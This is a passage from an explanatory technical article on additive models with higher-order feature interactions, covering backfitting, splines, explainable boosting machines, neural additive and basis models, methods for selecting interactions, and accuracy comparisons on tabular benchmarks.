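# Additive models with higher-order feature interactions and how their feature importances are read

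## What an additive model is and what an interaction adds

An additive model is a statistical model that predicts by adding up the outputs of functions, each of which takes one feature or a small group of features. A feature is a measured property of a case, such as a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel. Because the prediction is a sum, anyone with access to the model can see how much each function added to it.

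*A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions* (Enouen and Liu, 2026) describes how the reasons for using additive models have changed. Statisticians took them up in the 1980s because they could fit more than straight lines. Far more powerful methods have appeared since, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, and people now choose additive models mainly for their simplicity. Enouen and Liu rate them the most studied class of interpretable models, and the one closest to matching the best methods on tabular data (rows of cases, with columns whose meaning is clear).

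### From weights to curves

Linear regression is the simplest additive model. It predicts the expected outcome, E[y], from n features by giving each feature one weight and adding a constant b:

E[y] = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

With one weight per feature, an extra year of age changes the prediction by the same amount at 30 as at 80. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each weighted feature by a smooth function whose shape comes from the data, and gave the class its name:

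g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a component function. The component function of a single feature is that feature's main effect, and it can be plotted as a curve. Splines, decision trees and neural networks can all supply these curves. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted a model of this kind, with added terms for a few pairs of features, to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A single weight could not produce the model's curve for age, which is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero near 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86.

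The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which adding makes sense. For a quantity such as a house price, g usually leaves the expected outcome unchanged. A probability p must stay between 0 and 1, but a sum of curves can take any value, so the usual link for a yes-or-no outcome is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.1 has log-odds of −2.197. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts a score s back to a probability.

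For example, a simplified pneumonia model could use age, fever and blood pressure as its features. The values for age and fever are about the size Caruana and colleagues found, and the value for blood pressure is invented.

| Term | Patient's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | −2.20 |
| Age | 86 years | +0.35 |
| Temperature | 41.6 °C | +1.00 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 75 | −0.15 |
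| Score | | −1.00 |

The score of −1.00 corresponds to a probability of death of 0.27. Each contribution is the value of a component function at the patient's feature values, and the score is the sum of the three contributions and the constant.

Contributions add up in log-odds, not percentage points. Fever adds 1.00 to the score of every patient who has it, which multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The change in probability depends on the patient's score before fever is added. This patient's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.27, while that of a patient whose score was already 3 rises only from 0.95 to 0.98.

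### Features that matter only together

Two switches, at the top and bottom of a staircase, control one light, which is on when exactly one switch is up. If we code up and on as 1, and down and off as 0, the light is the exclusive or (XOR) of the switch positions x₁ and x₂. No sum of one function per switch can reproduce XOR. If the light were f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), its values in the two cases where the switches agree would have the same total as its values in the two cases where they differ, because both totals equal f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1). But the first total is 0 and the second is 2.

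Adding a third term gives x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is correct in all four cases. The new term is an interaction, a component function of two or more features that can't be written as a sum of functions of fewer features. The same function can also be split into terms in other ways. For example, a constant of 0.5 plus a table that holds +0.5 where x₁ and x₂ differ and −0.5 where they match describes the same light with no main effects. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) gives four seemingly contradictory sets of terms that all compute one function. A main effect therefore has a definite meaning only once a further rule fixes the split.

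*Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) gives a test for interactions that does not depend on how the formula is written. Two features interact if the effect of changing one on the output depends on the value of the other. For example, if two switches control one light, and flipping the first turns the light on when the second is down and off when the second is up, the switches interact. For smooth functions, the test is whether the mixed second derivative, ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂, is nonzero anywhere in the region covered by the data. For a group of n features, the test uses the n-th order mixed derivative, taken once with respect to each feature.

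A product in the formula does not prove that its features interact. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) gives the example log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The logarithm splits into 2 log x₁ + log x₃, so x₁ and x₃ do not interact, while x₂ and x₃ do. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) points out that two features can also be correlated without interacting, or interact strongly while uncorrelated.

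The pneumonia model contains an interaction between age and cancer. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer. Among patients with cancer, the pair's contribution is highest for the youngest and falls with age. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to the difference between childhood and adult cancers. A model with only main effects would have to apply the same age curve to both groups.

Whether features interact also depends on the link function, so a statement that two features interact is incomplete unless it names the outcome scale. The review *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) notes that a nonlinear change of scale can sometimes remove an interaction. For example, width and height interact in the area of a rectangle, which is their product, but not in the logarithm of the area, which is log width plus log height. In the three-feature example above, fever and age do not interact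 in log-odds, yet the effect of fever on the probability of death is different at each age.

### The general model and its order

Lou and colleagues extended the additive model with selected pairs, under the name GA²M. The same step works for triples and larger groups. Write u for a group of features and xᵤ for their values. The general model is

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵤ(xᵤ), summed over groups u of at most k features,

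where k is the order of the model. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, use this definition and note that once k equals the number of features, every function fits it. The reason is almost trivial: let the component function of the full group be the function itself, and set all the others to zero. A neural network is an additive model in that sense, and nobody understands it any better for the relabelling. The form helps a reader only when the groups are small and few.

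A test function of Friedman's shows the favourable case:

4 sin(πx₁) cos(πx₂) + 7x₃² + 15(x₄ + 0.4)(x₅ − 0.6)(x₆ + 0.2) + 5 sin(π(x₇ + 0.1)x₈)

Eight features form 255 possible groups, and this function needs four of them: one single feature, two pairs and a triple. The largest group has three features, so the function's order is 3, and rewriting the function cannot lower it. In *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026) proved the corresponding result for the rules by which network nodes update their states. Every exact description of such a rule requires the same number of variables to act jointly in at least one term.

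The triple also shows what goes wrong when a model's order is too low. At x₆ = −0.2 the third term vanishes, and x₄ and x₅ appear not to interact. Below that value their interaction changes sign. A model limited to pairs must average over these cases, so its surface for x₄ and x₅ may describe few actual cases. Friedman gives this as a general warning about leaving out higher-order interactions that are present.

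### How many terms there could be

The number of possible groups grows quickly. For 30 features the counts are:

| Order | Groups of exactly this size | Component functions up to this order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 435 | 465 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 4,525 |
| 4 | 27,405 | 31,930 |
| 30 | 1 | 1,073,741,823 |

Fitting so many functions is the first difficulty. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) observe that estimating 465 linear coefficients is reasonable, but training hundreds of neural networks, one for each curve or surface, is much less so. Data run short as well as computing time. If every feature is cut into ten intervals, a curve has 10 values to estimate, a pair has 100 and a triple has 1,000, and many of those cells will contain no cases. Modellers therefore leave most groups out. The pneumonia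 model, for example, uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 features. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) still call choosing the right groups a central challenge.

The other problem is reading the model, and researchers disagree about where the difficulty starts. Lou and colleagues held that a model with pairs stays intelligible because each pair fits on a heat map, a coloured grid with one feature along each side. But *BAM* (2026) calls models with pairwise surfaces hard to interpret intuitively because each surface can have a complicated shape, and *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes the pairs as sacrificing interpretability for accuracy. Both papers propose more restricted replacements, so their criticism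 is not entirely disinterested, but counting the terms supports it. In a model with 30 features and every pair included, age appears in one curve and 29 surfaces, and a reader has to consult all 30 to learn what age does for a given patient. An interaction among three features needs a series of heat maps.

Interaction terms raised accuracy slightly in two studies. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived. Logistic regression, which is linear in log-odds, reached 0.843. Replacing its weights with curves raised AUC to 0.854, and adding pairwise interactions raised it to 0.858. For predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the figures were 0.752, 0.780 and 0.783. The curves produced most of the gain on both tasks. Enouen and Liu's 2022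 experiments tested higher orders on a hospital dataset with 30 features. AUC was 0.848 at order 1, 0.855 at order 2, and 0.856 at both order 3 and order 5.

Results like these explain why *LIT-LVM* (2025) describes pairs as the usual "sweet spot" between flexibility and interpretability. But these results come from medical tables whose columns are already meaningful quantities. The value of a single pixel means very little without its neighbours, and these results give no reason to think that pairs would be enough for images.

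### Explaining one prediction, and explaining a model

An additive model can be used to explain a single case or to describe a whole dataset. For a single case, the explanation is the list of contributions, which can be sorted by size. The hospital-return model gave one patient a probability of 0.9326. The largest contributions came from 40 inpatient visits in total (+0.31), 19 in the last twelve months (+0.30), 10 in the last six (+0.28) and 4 in the last three (+0.21), followed by two drugs. A second patient had almost the same probability, 0.9264, but the six largest contributions all came from drugs, most of them connected with chemotherapy.

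A summary over a dataset gives each term one number for all patients, such as the accuracy the model loses without that term. Visit counts rank high in such a summary for this model, but that ranking would have been a poor guide to the second patient.

Even for one patient, a list of the largest terms can leave out much of the prediction. The first patient's predicted probability of 0.9326 is a log-odds of about 2.6. The baseline is near −2.3, so the contributions of the model's 4,456 terms must add up to roughly 4.9. The six largest supply 1.5 of that. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms do not fully explain a prediction, and add that the number relevant to any one patient is often below a hundred.

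The list of terms behind an additive model's prediction may be long, but it consists of the numbers the model added up. Most neural networks provide no such list, so their users turn to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method applied after training produces scores or a simpler stand-in model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a stand-in cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. A stand-in that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a user does not know which cases those are.

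A stand-in can also match a model's predictions without computing them in the same way. In Rudin's example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions but would be a false account of how the model computes them.

For additive models, the two approaches can give the same result. A popular family of post-hoc methods uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among participants, to divide a prediction among features. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that such an explanation recovers the component functions exactly if it can score groups of features as large as the model's largest interaction. If the explanation gives only one score per feature and the model contains interactions, each interaction is divided among the scores of the features involved, so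 the score for age can vary between patients of the same age.

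## How the curves and surfaces are fitted

Every procedure for fitting an additive model has to adjust the curves to one another, because features are often correlated. If older patients tend to have higher blood pressure, a curve fitted to age alone includes part of the effect of blood pressure, and adding a separately fitted blood pressure curve counts that part twice. The choice between splines, trees and neural networks also affects what the plots show.

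### Backfitting

The statisticians Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman introduced backfitting in 1985. It has five steps:

1. Set the constant to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Take the first feature. From each case's outcome, subtract the constant and the values of all the other curves. The remainder is the residual.
3. Fit a curve to the residuals, using only this feature. Any method that draws a curve through scattered points will do.
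4. Subtract the curve's average over the data, so that its values average to zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next feature. After the last feature, return to the first, and stop when the curves no longer change.

Without the centring in step 4, one curve could rise by 5 and another fall by 5 with no effect on any prediction.

For example, suppose that a large flat costs 4 more than a small one and a central flat costs 2 more than an outlying one, in hundreds of euros a month. Of eight flats, three are large and central (rent 16), three are small and outlying (10), one is large and outlying (14), and one is small and central (12). The average rent is 13. The correct contributions are +2 for a large flat and +1 for a central one, with the same values negative for small and outlying flats. Backfitting approaches them as follows:

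| Round | Large flat | Central flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.50 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +2.13 | +0.94 |
| 3 | +2.03 | +0.98 |
| Correct value | +2.00 | +1.00 |

The first round overstates the effect of size, because large flats are usually central. Each later round removes three quarters of the remaining error. A stronger correlation between size and location would make the error shrink more slowly. If every large flat were central and every small one outlying, the procedure could not separate the two effects and would attribute both to whichever feature it fitted first.

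A yes-or-no outcome needs an extra step because an observed 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, which leaves no usable residual on that scale. Hastie and Tibshirani's procedure replaces the outcome with an approximation on the log-odds scale, backfits to that approximation, and then updates it. For a pair of features, backfitting fits a surface to the residuals instead of a curve.

### Splines and the smoothness penalty

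The traditional curve for step 3 is a spline, a chain of cubic polynomials that join without a visible break or kink. A spline with enough pieces can pass through every data point, including the noise. A penalised spline prevents this by choosing the curve f that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

where yᵢ is the outcome of case i or, within backfitting, its residual. The sum measures how far the curve misses the data. The integral measures how much the curve bends. It is zero for a straight line and grows quickly with ripples: doubling the number of waves in a curve while keeping their height makes the integral 16 times as large.

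The number λ controls how strongly the fit penalizes bending. At zero, the curve follows the data points as closely as it can. At a very large value, it becomes a straight line, and if every feature's curve does this, the model is a linear regression. Modellers usually choose λ by checking how well the curve predicts cases left out of the fit, or by using a formula that estimates this.

A penalised spline suits effects that change gradually, but it can't show a jump. Suppose a hospital treats patients differently from their 65th birthday, and the risk of death drops at that age. The spline turns the drop into a slope that begins a few years before 65, when the risk hasn't yet changed. Where there are few cases, the penalty outweighs the data and the curve continues almost straight, which makes it look reliable even though very little evidence supports it.

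### Small trees in rotation

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) build their curves from decision trees. They developed from the work of Lou, Caruana and colleagues, and Microsoft's open-source package InterpretML implements them. A small tree that uses one feature is a step function: it might add 0.3 above age 70 and subtract 0.1 below. Training goes as follows:

1. Divide each feature's range into bins. Jia and colleagues allowed up to 256 per feature.
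2. Fit a tree with a few leaves to the residuals, using only the first feature.
3. Multiply the tree's output by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and add the result to that feature's curve.
4. Update the residuals and do the same for the next feature. Continue in rotation for up to thousands of rounds, until predictions for held-out cases stop improving.
5. Add up all the trees for each feature. Every tree is constant within a bin, so the sum is one number per bin, and a lookup table can replace the trees.

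The software usually repeats the fit on several random subsets of the data and averages the resulting tables. The spread between the tables determines the error bars on the curve.

With a small learning rate, the order of the features hardly matters, but the stopping point does. In the flats example, with a rate of 0.01, the contributions are about +1.4 for a large flat and +1.0 for a central one after 100 rounds, and +1.96 and +1.04 after 500. Stopping at 100 rounds would make the effects of size and location look more similar than they are.

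*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* contrasts the smooth curves of penalised splines with the step functions of boosted trees, which can follow sharp changes. An EBM can place the drop in risk at exactly 65. It also produces steps where the true effect is gradual, and a plot alone does not show whether a small step reflects a real difference between patients or chance variation in the sample. A few cases can set the height of the curve in a bin with little data, and the curve is flat beyond the last split.

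Once the curves are fitted, the software freezes them and selects some pairs of features by a separate procedure. It then fits the remaining residuals with small trees that split on both features of a pair, again taking the pairs in rotation. The result for each pair is a grid of numbers. Because the curves are fitted first, the grids mostly capture what the curves could not express.

### One network per feature

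The neural additive model (NAM), which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a small neural network for each curve. Each network takes one feature and outputs one number, and the model adds these numbers. Modeling a pair of features together requires a network with two inputs.

All the networks are trained together rather than in turn. Each training step computes predictions for a batch of cases, calculates how each weight in every network affects the error, and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. In *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022) used networks that each had three hidden layers, of 64, 64 and 32 units, and 6,401 parameters in total.

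With the most common type of unit, such a network produces a curve made of straight segments. The curve can be very steep, but it has no true jumps. Agarwal and colleagues also proposed a unit with exponential weights, which makes sharp changes easier to learn. The network has no built-in equivalent of the spline's bending penalty, so training needs other restraints. Radenovic and colleagues list several, including penalties on large weights and on large contributions.

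When each feature has its own network, a dataset with thousands of features needs thousands of networks. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) reduces the count by keeping only a fixed number of features. On datasets with 4,296 and 5,000 features, versions that kept 500 were the most accurate of the additive models compared, but versions that kept only 50 did worse than other additive models.

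### Shared basis functions

Features in large datasets are often correlated, so Radenovic and colleagues reasoned that their curves could share a small stock of shapes. Their neural basis model (NBM) has one network for all features, with one input and B outputs. The outputs are the basis functions h₁ to h_B, and each feature's curve is a weighted sum of them:

fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ₁h₁(xᵢ) + aᵢ₂h₂(xᵢ) + … + aᵢ_B h_B(xᵢ)

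All features share the same basis functions, and each feature has its own weights a. For example, if one basis function were a rising line and another a hump, the curve for age might be mostly the line and the curve for blood pressure mostly the hump. Pairs of features use a second network with two inputs. Radenovic and colleagues recommend 100 basis functions for curves and 200 for pairs.

An NBM saves parameters because each added feature needs fewer of them. In a NAM, each feature adds 6,402 parameters, counting its own network and one weight. The shared network of an NBM has 62,820 parameters, and each feature adds only 101 more.

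| Features | NAM parameters | NBM parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64,020 | 63,830 |
| 100 | 640,200 | 72,920 |
| 1,000 | 6,402,000 | 163,820 |

The NBM also processed about four to seven times as many cases per second as the NAM on most datasets. The difference was far larger for a collection of news articles with 146,016 word features, of which 99.9% are zero in a typical article. The NBM computes the basis functions for zero once and reuses them, while a NAM runs a separate network for every absent word. Radenovic and colleagues could not complete training on this dataset with NAMs or EBMs. Modeling pairs of features takes many parameters even when the basis functions are shared. For 278 features describing birds, the order-2 NBM had 66 million parameters and the order-2 NAM had 320 million.

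Sharing also changes the curves where data are sparse. Radenovic and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on California house prices, starting from different random weights. The standard deviation between runs, averaged over the eight features' curves, was 0.99 for NAMs and 0.20 for NBMs, and the NAM curves diverged most where there were few cases. The NAM's error still barely varied, averaging 0.572 with a standard deviation of 0.005 over ten runs. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee stable curves, because the regions where the curves disagree contain too few cases to affect the error.

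The NBMs' curves may still be wrong in those regions, even though they agree more closely with one another. A feature's weights depend mainly on the regions where its data lie, and the shared shapes extend the curve beyond them. All 100 runs used the same data, so the test measured sensitivity to the starting weights, not to the sample.

### Accuracy compared with black-box models

Radenovic and colleagues' 2022 results show how much the answer depends on the dataset. Their comparisons include XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program that can combine any features.

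| Model | House prices (error, lower is better) | Credit risk (AUC) | Forest type (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.7354 | 0.7909 | 0.7254 |
| NBM, order 1 | 0.5638 | 0.8048 | 0.7369 |
| NBM, order 2 | 0.4779 | 0.8029 | 0.8908 |
| XGBoost | 0.4428 | 0.7925 | 0.8860 |
| Neural network | 0.5014 | 0.7936 | 0.9694 |

For credit risk, adding pairs to the curves did not improve the model. For forest type, pairs raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, and adding triples raised it to 0.9634, close to the neural network's. Radenovic and colleagues still consider triples too hard to visualise to be interpretable. They conclude that pairs match or beat black-box models on six of seven datasets, but that count is too favourable because XGBoost has a lower error than the pairs model on house prices.

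More recent evidence comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard that uses 51 datasets selected from 1,053, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. Methods are scored by AUC for two classes, log-loss for more than two, and root-mean-square error for regression. The results are combined into an Elo rating, which reflects how often one method beats another. A lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

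*TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the 99-entry leaderboard from October 2026. By then, tabular foundation models held the top places. These are large networks trained on many other tables, often synthetic, that predict new rows from a labelled table without further training.

| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 |
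| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,476 | 1,464 | 1,670 |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

All entries except TabPFN-3.5 are tuned and averaged over several settings. The ratings imply that XGBoost beats the EBM about 59% of the time on classification and 84% on regression. TabPFN-3.5 beats the EBM about 97% of the time overall.

Elo ratings depend on how often a method wins, but not by how much. The leaderboard also reports the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than a given method's, averaged over datasets. This average gap is 20.6% for the EBM, close to XGBoost's 17.8%, and both are far behind the foundation model TabPFN-3.5, at 7.6%.

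*TabArena* cites Lou and colleagues' work on pairwise interactions as a source for its EBM, and InterpretML normally includes them, so the entry is best read as an order-2 model. Its score may overstate the performance of the model a person would read, because averaging the probabilities from many EBMs does not produce a single additive model in log-odds.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) repeats a common description of EBMs as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost. The leaderboard scores with default settings roughly support this, at 1,192 for the EBM and 1,209 for XGBoost. Tuning and averaging add 150 points to XGBoost's score but only 63 to the EBM's.

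Order-1 models show the same difference between regression and classification. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, XGBoost beat a model with only main effects on 12 of 14 regression datasets but 5 of 10 classification datasets. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no label carries less information than a number, so less of the detail that curves miss can be learned from the data.

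Additive models compare better with other models on small datasets. Jia and colleagues ranked six models by mean absolute error on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features. The foundation model TabPFN had the best average rank, 1.63, followed by an EBM with four interactions at 2.26 and XGBoost at 3.30. A spline model with the same four interactions averaged 4.65, behind linear regression at 4.33. Since the two additive models had the same interactions, the gap between them comes from the fitting. The spline model probably overfitted, because it is more flexible than linear regression but ranked below it. This may reflect the settings of the spline software more than splines in general.

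On some problems, the choice of model barely affects predictive performance. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores of 0.8430 for an EBM, 0.8430 for XGBoost, 0.8432 for a neural network and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. The EBM was within 0.005 of every competitor, the margin the study had set in advance. But the EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

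## Choosing which interactions to include

There are roughly 4 × 10²³ ways to pick the pneumonia model's 10 pairs from the 1,035 possible ones, too many to fit a model for each and keep the best. Some models avoid the problem by keeping every interaction in a compressed form. Most methods instead search for interactions by scoring groups of features one at a time, or by fitting many groups together under a penalty that removes the weak ones.

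### Penalising whole functions

Statisticians first developed the penalty for single features. Ravikumar, Lafferty and colleagues (2007), in *Sparse Additive Models*, dealt with tables that have more features than cases, where an ordinary additive model has enough freedom to fit the noise. Their sparse additive model minimises

½ E(y − Σ fⱼ(xⱼ))² + λ Σ √E(fⱼ(xⱼ)²)

The first part is the squared error. The second adds up the sizes of the component functions, each measured by its root-mean-square contribution over the data. λ controls only size. The smoother determines how much a curve may bend, and any smoother can be used.

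The fitting algorithm is backfitting with one added step. After smoothing the residuals for a feature, it computes the size s of the resulting curve and multiplies the curve by 1 − λ/s, or by zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.5, a curve of size 2 keeps three quarters of its height, a curve of size 0.6 keeps a sixth, and a curve of size 0.5 or less is set to zero. A penalty on the squared size would shrink weak curves without removing them, because the amount it shrinks a curve falls toward zero as the curve does.

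The lasso, a standard method for linear regression, penalises the absolute value of each coefficient and can set some to zero. In a linear model this removes whole features, because each feature has one coefficient. A curve usually has several, one for each basic shape it combines, and the lasso can delete some and leave others. For example, a curve with coefficients 0.3 and 0.4 on two uncorrelated shapes of size 1 has size 0.5. With λ = 0.35, the lasso reduces the coefficients to 0 and 0.05, which keeps the feature but changes the curve's shape. The penalty on the whole function reduces them to 0.09 and 0.12, which keeps the shape at 30% of its original height. At λ = 0.5, this penalty removes both coefficients.

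Ravikumar and colleagues tried the method on 506 records of Boston house values. To the 10 real features they added 20 useless ones, half of them random numbers and half shuffled copies of the real features. The model dropped all 20, but it also dropped four real features that other analyses of the same data had kept. For a spam filter trained on 300 emails with 57 features, the error was 10.8% at the best penalty, 11.2% with all the features, and 20.1% with only two. They also used the test emails to choose the penalty, so the 10.8% figure is slightly optimistic. *Sparse Additive Model using Symmetric Nonnegative Definite Smoothers* (2014) later proposed a variant of the algorithm that did better in its own numerical comparisons.

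The same penalty can apply to the surface for a pair of features, which Ravikumar and colleagues suggested as future work. But the fit must then start with every candidate surface. Enouen and Liu judged this infeasible for larger groups of features because there are too many possible groups.

### The heredity rule

Heredity rules shorten the list of candidates before scoring. Under strong heredity, a pair is a candidate only if the model already contains the main effects of both features. Weak heredity requires at least one. If 10 of 30 features have main effects worth keeping, strong heredity reduces the 435 possible pairs to 45, and weak heredity reduces them to 245. GAMI-Net, a neural additive model with pairwise interactions, uses the weak rule. For triples and larger groups, the rule can require that enough of the smaller groups inside them have already been selected.

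The rule assumes that features which matter together usually matter separately too. How safe this assumption is depends on what "matter separately" means. Under a loose definition, a feature qualifies if changing it ever changes the output, which is true of every feature in a genuine interaction. Under a strict definition, the feature's own curve must not be flat. The two staircase switches meet only the loose definition, because their own curves are flat.

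### Ranking pairs with a four-cell fit

Lou and colleagues introduced FAST in their 2013 paper on pairwise interactions. It scores every pair of features and needs no heredity rule. It takes as input a model with only main effects and that model's residuals.

1. For a pair of features, choose one cut point on each. The two cuts divide the cases into four cells.
2. Predict the residuals in each cell by their average, and compute the squared error that remains.
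3. Try every combination of cut points. The lowest error becomes the pair's score.
4. Rank all pairs by score, and fit full surfaces only for those at the top.

For the staircase light, the best model without interactions predicts 0.5 in all four cases, so the residuals are +0.5 where the switches differ and −0.5 where they match. Cutting once on each switch puts each case in its own cell, which reduces the total squared error from 1 to 0.

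The crude fit makes the search fast. If each feature has 32 bins, a pair has 31 × 31 = 961 combinations of cuts, and all 435 pairs of 30 features need about 418,000 four-cell fits. With running totals of the residuals, each fit takes only a few additions. Lou and colleagues found that models with pairs chosen this way were almost as accurate as the best unrestricted models on several real datasets. Explainable boosting machines still use FAST to choose their pairs.

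FAST ranks only pairs of features, and its four-cell fit can miss a pattern that changes direction several times. On a four-by-four chequerboard, the best four-cell fit explains only a ninth of the variance, although the pattern is pure interaction. A pair may also score well without interacting if training stops before the single-feature curves are complete, because the four cell averages can express leftover main effects.

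### Detecting larger groups in a trained network

Sparse interaction additive networks extend the search to groups of three or more features. Enouen and Liu start from an ordinary neural network that can combine all the features, and use it to identify which groups a second, additive network should contain.

1. Train the ordinary network on the data.
2. Score each single feature on a set of validation cases, and keep those whose average score exceeds a threshold.
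3. Form pairs from the features that passed, score them, and keep the strongest. Do the same for triples and larger groups, up to a chosen order. A group is a candidate only if more than half of the smaller groups inside it have passed.
4. Train an additive network with one small subnetwork for each group kept.

The scores come from Archipelago, an existing detection method that compares a case with a reference input. For a pair, it takes the network's output with both features at the case's values, subtracts the two outputs with only one feature at its case value, and adds the output with both at reference values. It divides the result by the changes in the two features and squares it. The score is zero if the features' effects simply add up. For the staircase light, with both switches up as the case and both down as the reference, the calculation is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and the score is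 4. Archipelago does this twice, with the remaining features first at the case's values and then at the reference values, so a pair takes 8 predictions per validation case and a triple takes 16.

Enouen and Liu tested the method on seven datasets. For the hospital data with 30 features, the order-2 model needed 45 component functions out of a possible 465. Results for the other six datasets were:

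| Dataset | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy (error) | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| Bike rentals (error) | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| House prices (error) | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Song year (error) | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
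| Higgs boson (AUC) | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

On the bike rental data, the interaction between hour and working day accounts for most of the improvement. Rentals peak at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days, while demand on days off is steady through the afternoon. The surface for hour and working day, together with a curve for temperature, explains 84% of the variance. On the energy data, every interaction made the model worse. The ordinary network still performed best on the two largest datasets, which suggests that they contain interactions among more than five features.

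The paper reports an average rank of 3.00, the best of the eight models compared. It calculates this average using whichever interaction order did best on each test set. With order 5 on every dataset, the average would be about 3.29, still better than the runner-up's 3.71.

The selected groups can also improve a different kind of model. When Enouen and Liu added the selected triples to an additive model built from trees, its error in predicting house prices fell from 0.222 to 0.175.

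Selecting interactions adds computing time that the published timings do not include. On three small datasets, training the additive network with every pair took between 0.7 and 6 minutes, while the tree-based model took nearly an hour. The network runs skipped the selection step, so a full run would also need time to train the first network and score the groups.

### Reading interactions from a foundation model

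Jia and colleagues use a tabular foundation model in place of the ordinary network. Their method, TabDistill, works as follows:

1. Give the labelled table to the foundation model TabPFN-2.
2. For one row, mask different subsets of the features and record the predictions. A program called SPEX does this with a budget of 500 queries.
3. Approximate those predictions by a sum with few terms, and use its coefficients to score groups of features.
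4. Repeat for the other rows, count how often each group appears, and pass the most frequent groups to an explainable boosting machine.

For a table with 1,000 rows, 500 queries per row require 500,000 predictions from a large model, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge is a lot of computation. They limited the search to groups of three and tested it on 79 small datasets with at most nine features. Nine features form only 36 pairs, which FAST can check almost instantly, so the tests provide little evidence of how well TabDistill would perform in a large search.

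The comparison ranked nine selectors by the accuracy of the boosting machine that used their choices. Lower ranks are better.

| Interactions allowed | TabDistill, regression error | FAST, regression error | TabDistill, AUC | FAST, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 4.79 | 3.25 | 4.66 |
| 6 | 3.27 | 4.68 | 4.00 | 3.66 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 3.59 | 3.77 |

TabDistill's lead is clearest when the model is limited to one interaction. With five or six interactions, FAST was ahead by AUC. Seven of the nine selectors were versions of TabDistill with different scoring formulas, so FAST could drop several places by finishing just behind a group of them. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. Jia and colleagues describe only one case in detail, predicting the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500s, where the average error was 536 with TabDistill's ten interactions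 and 540 with FAST's.

In the Fiat data, TabDistill also found a three-way interaction between latitude, longitude and model type, which a method limited to pairs cannot select. Sport models had their lowest median price in the north-east of the area covered, where other models had their highest. These medians do not adjust for age or mileage, so older sport cars in the north-east could produce the same pattern.

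### Choosing features during training

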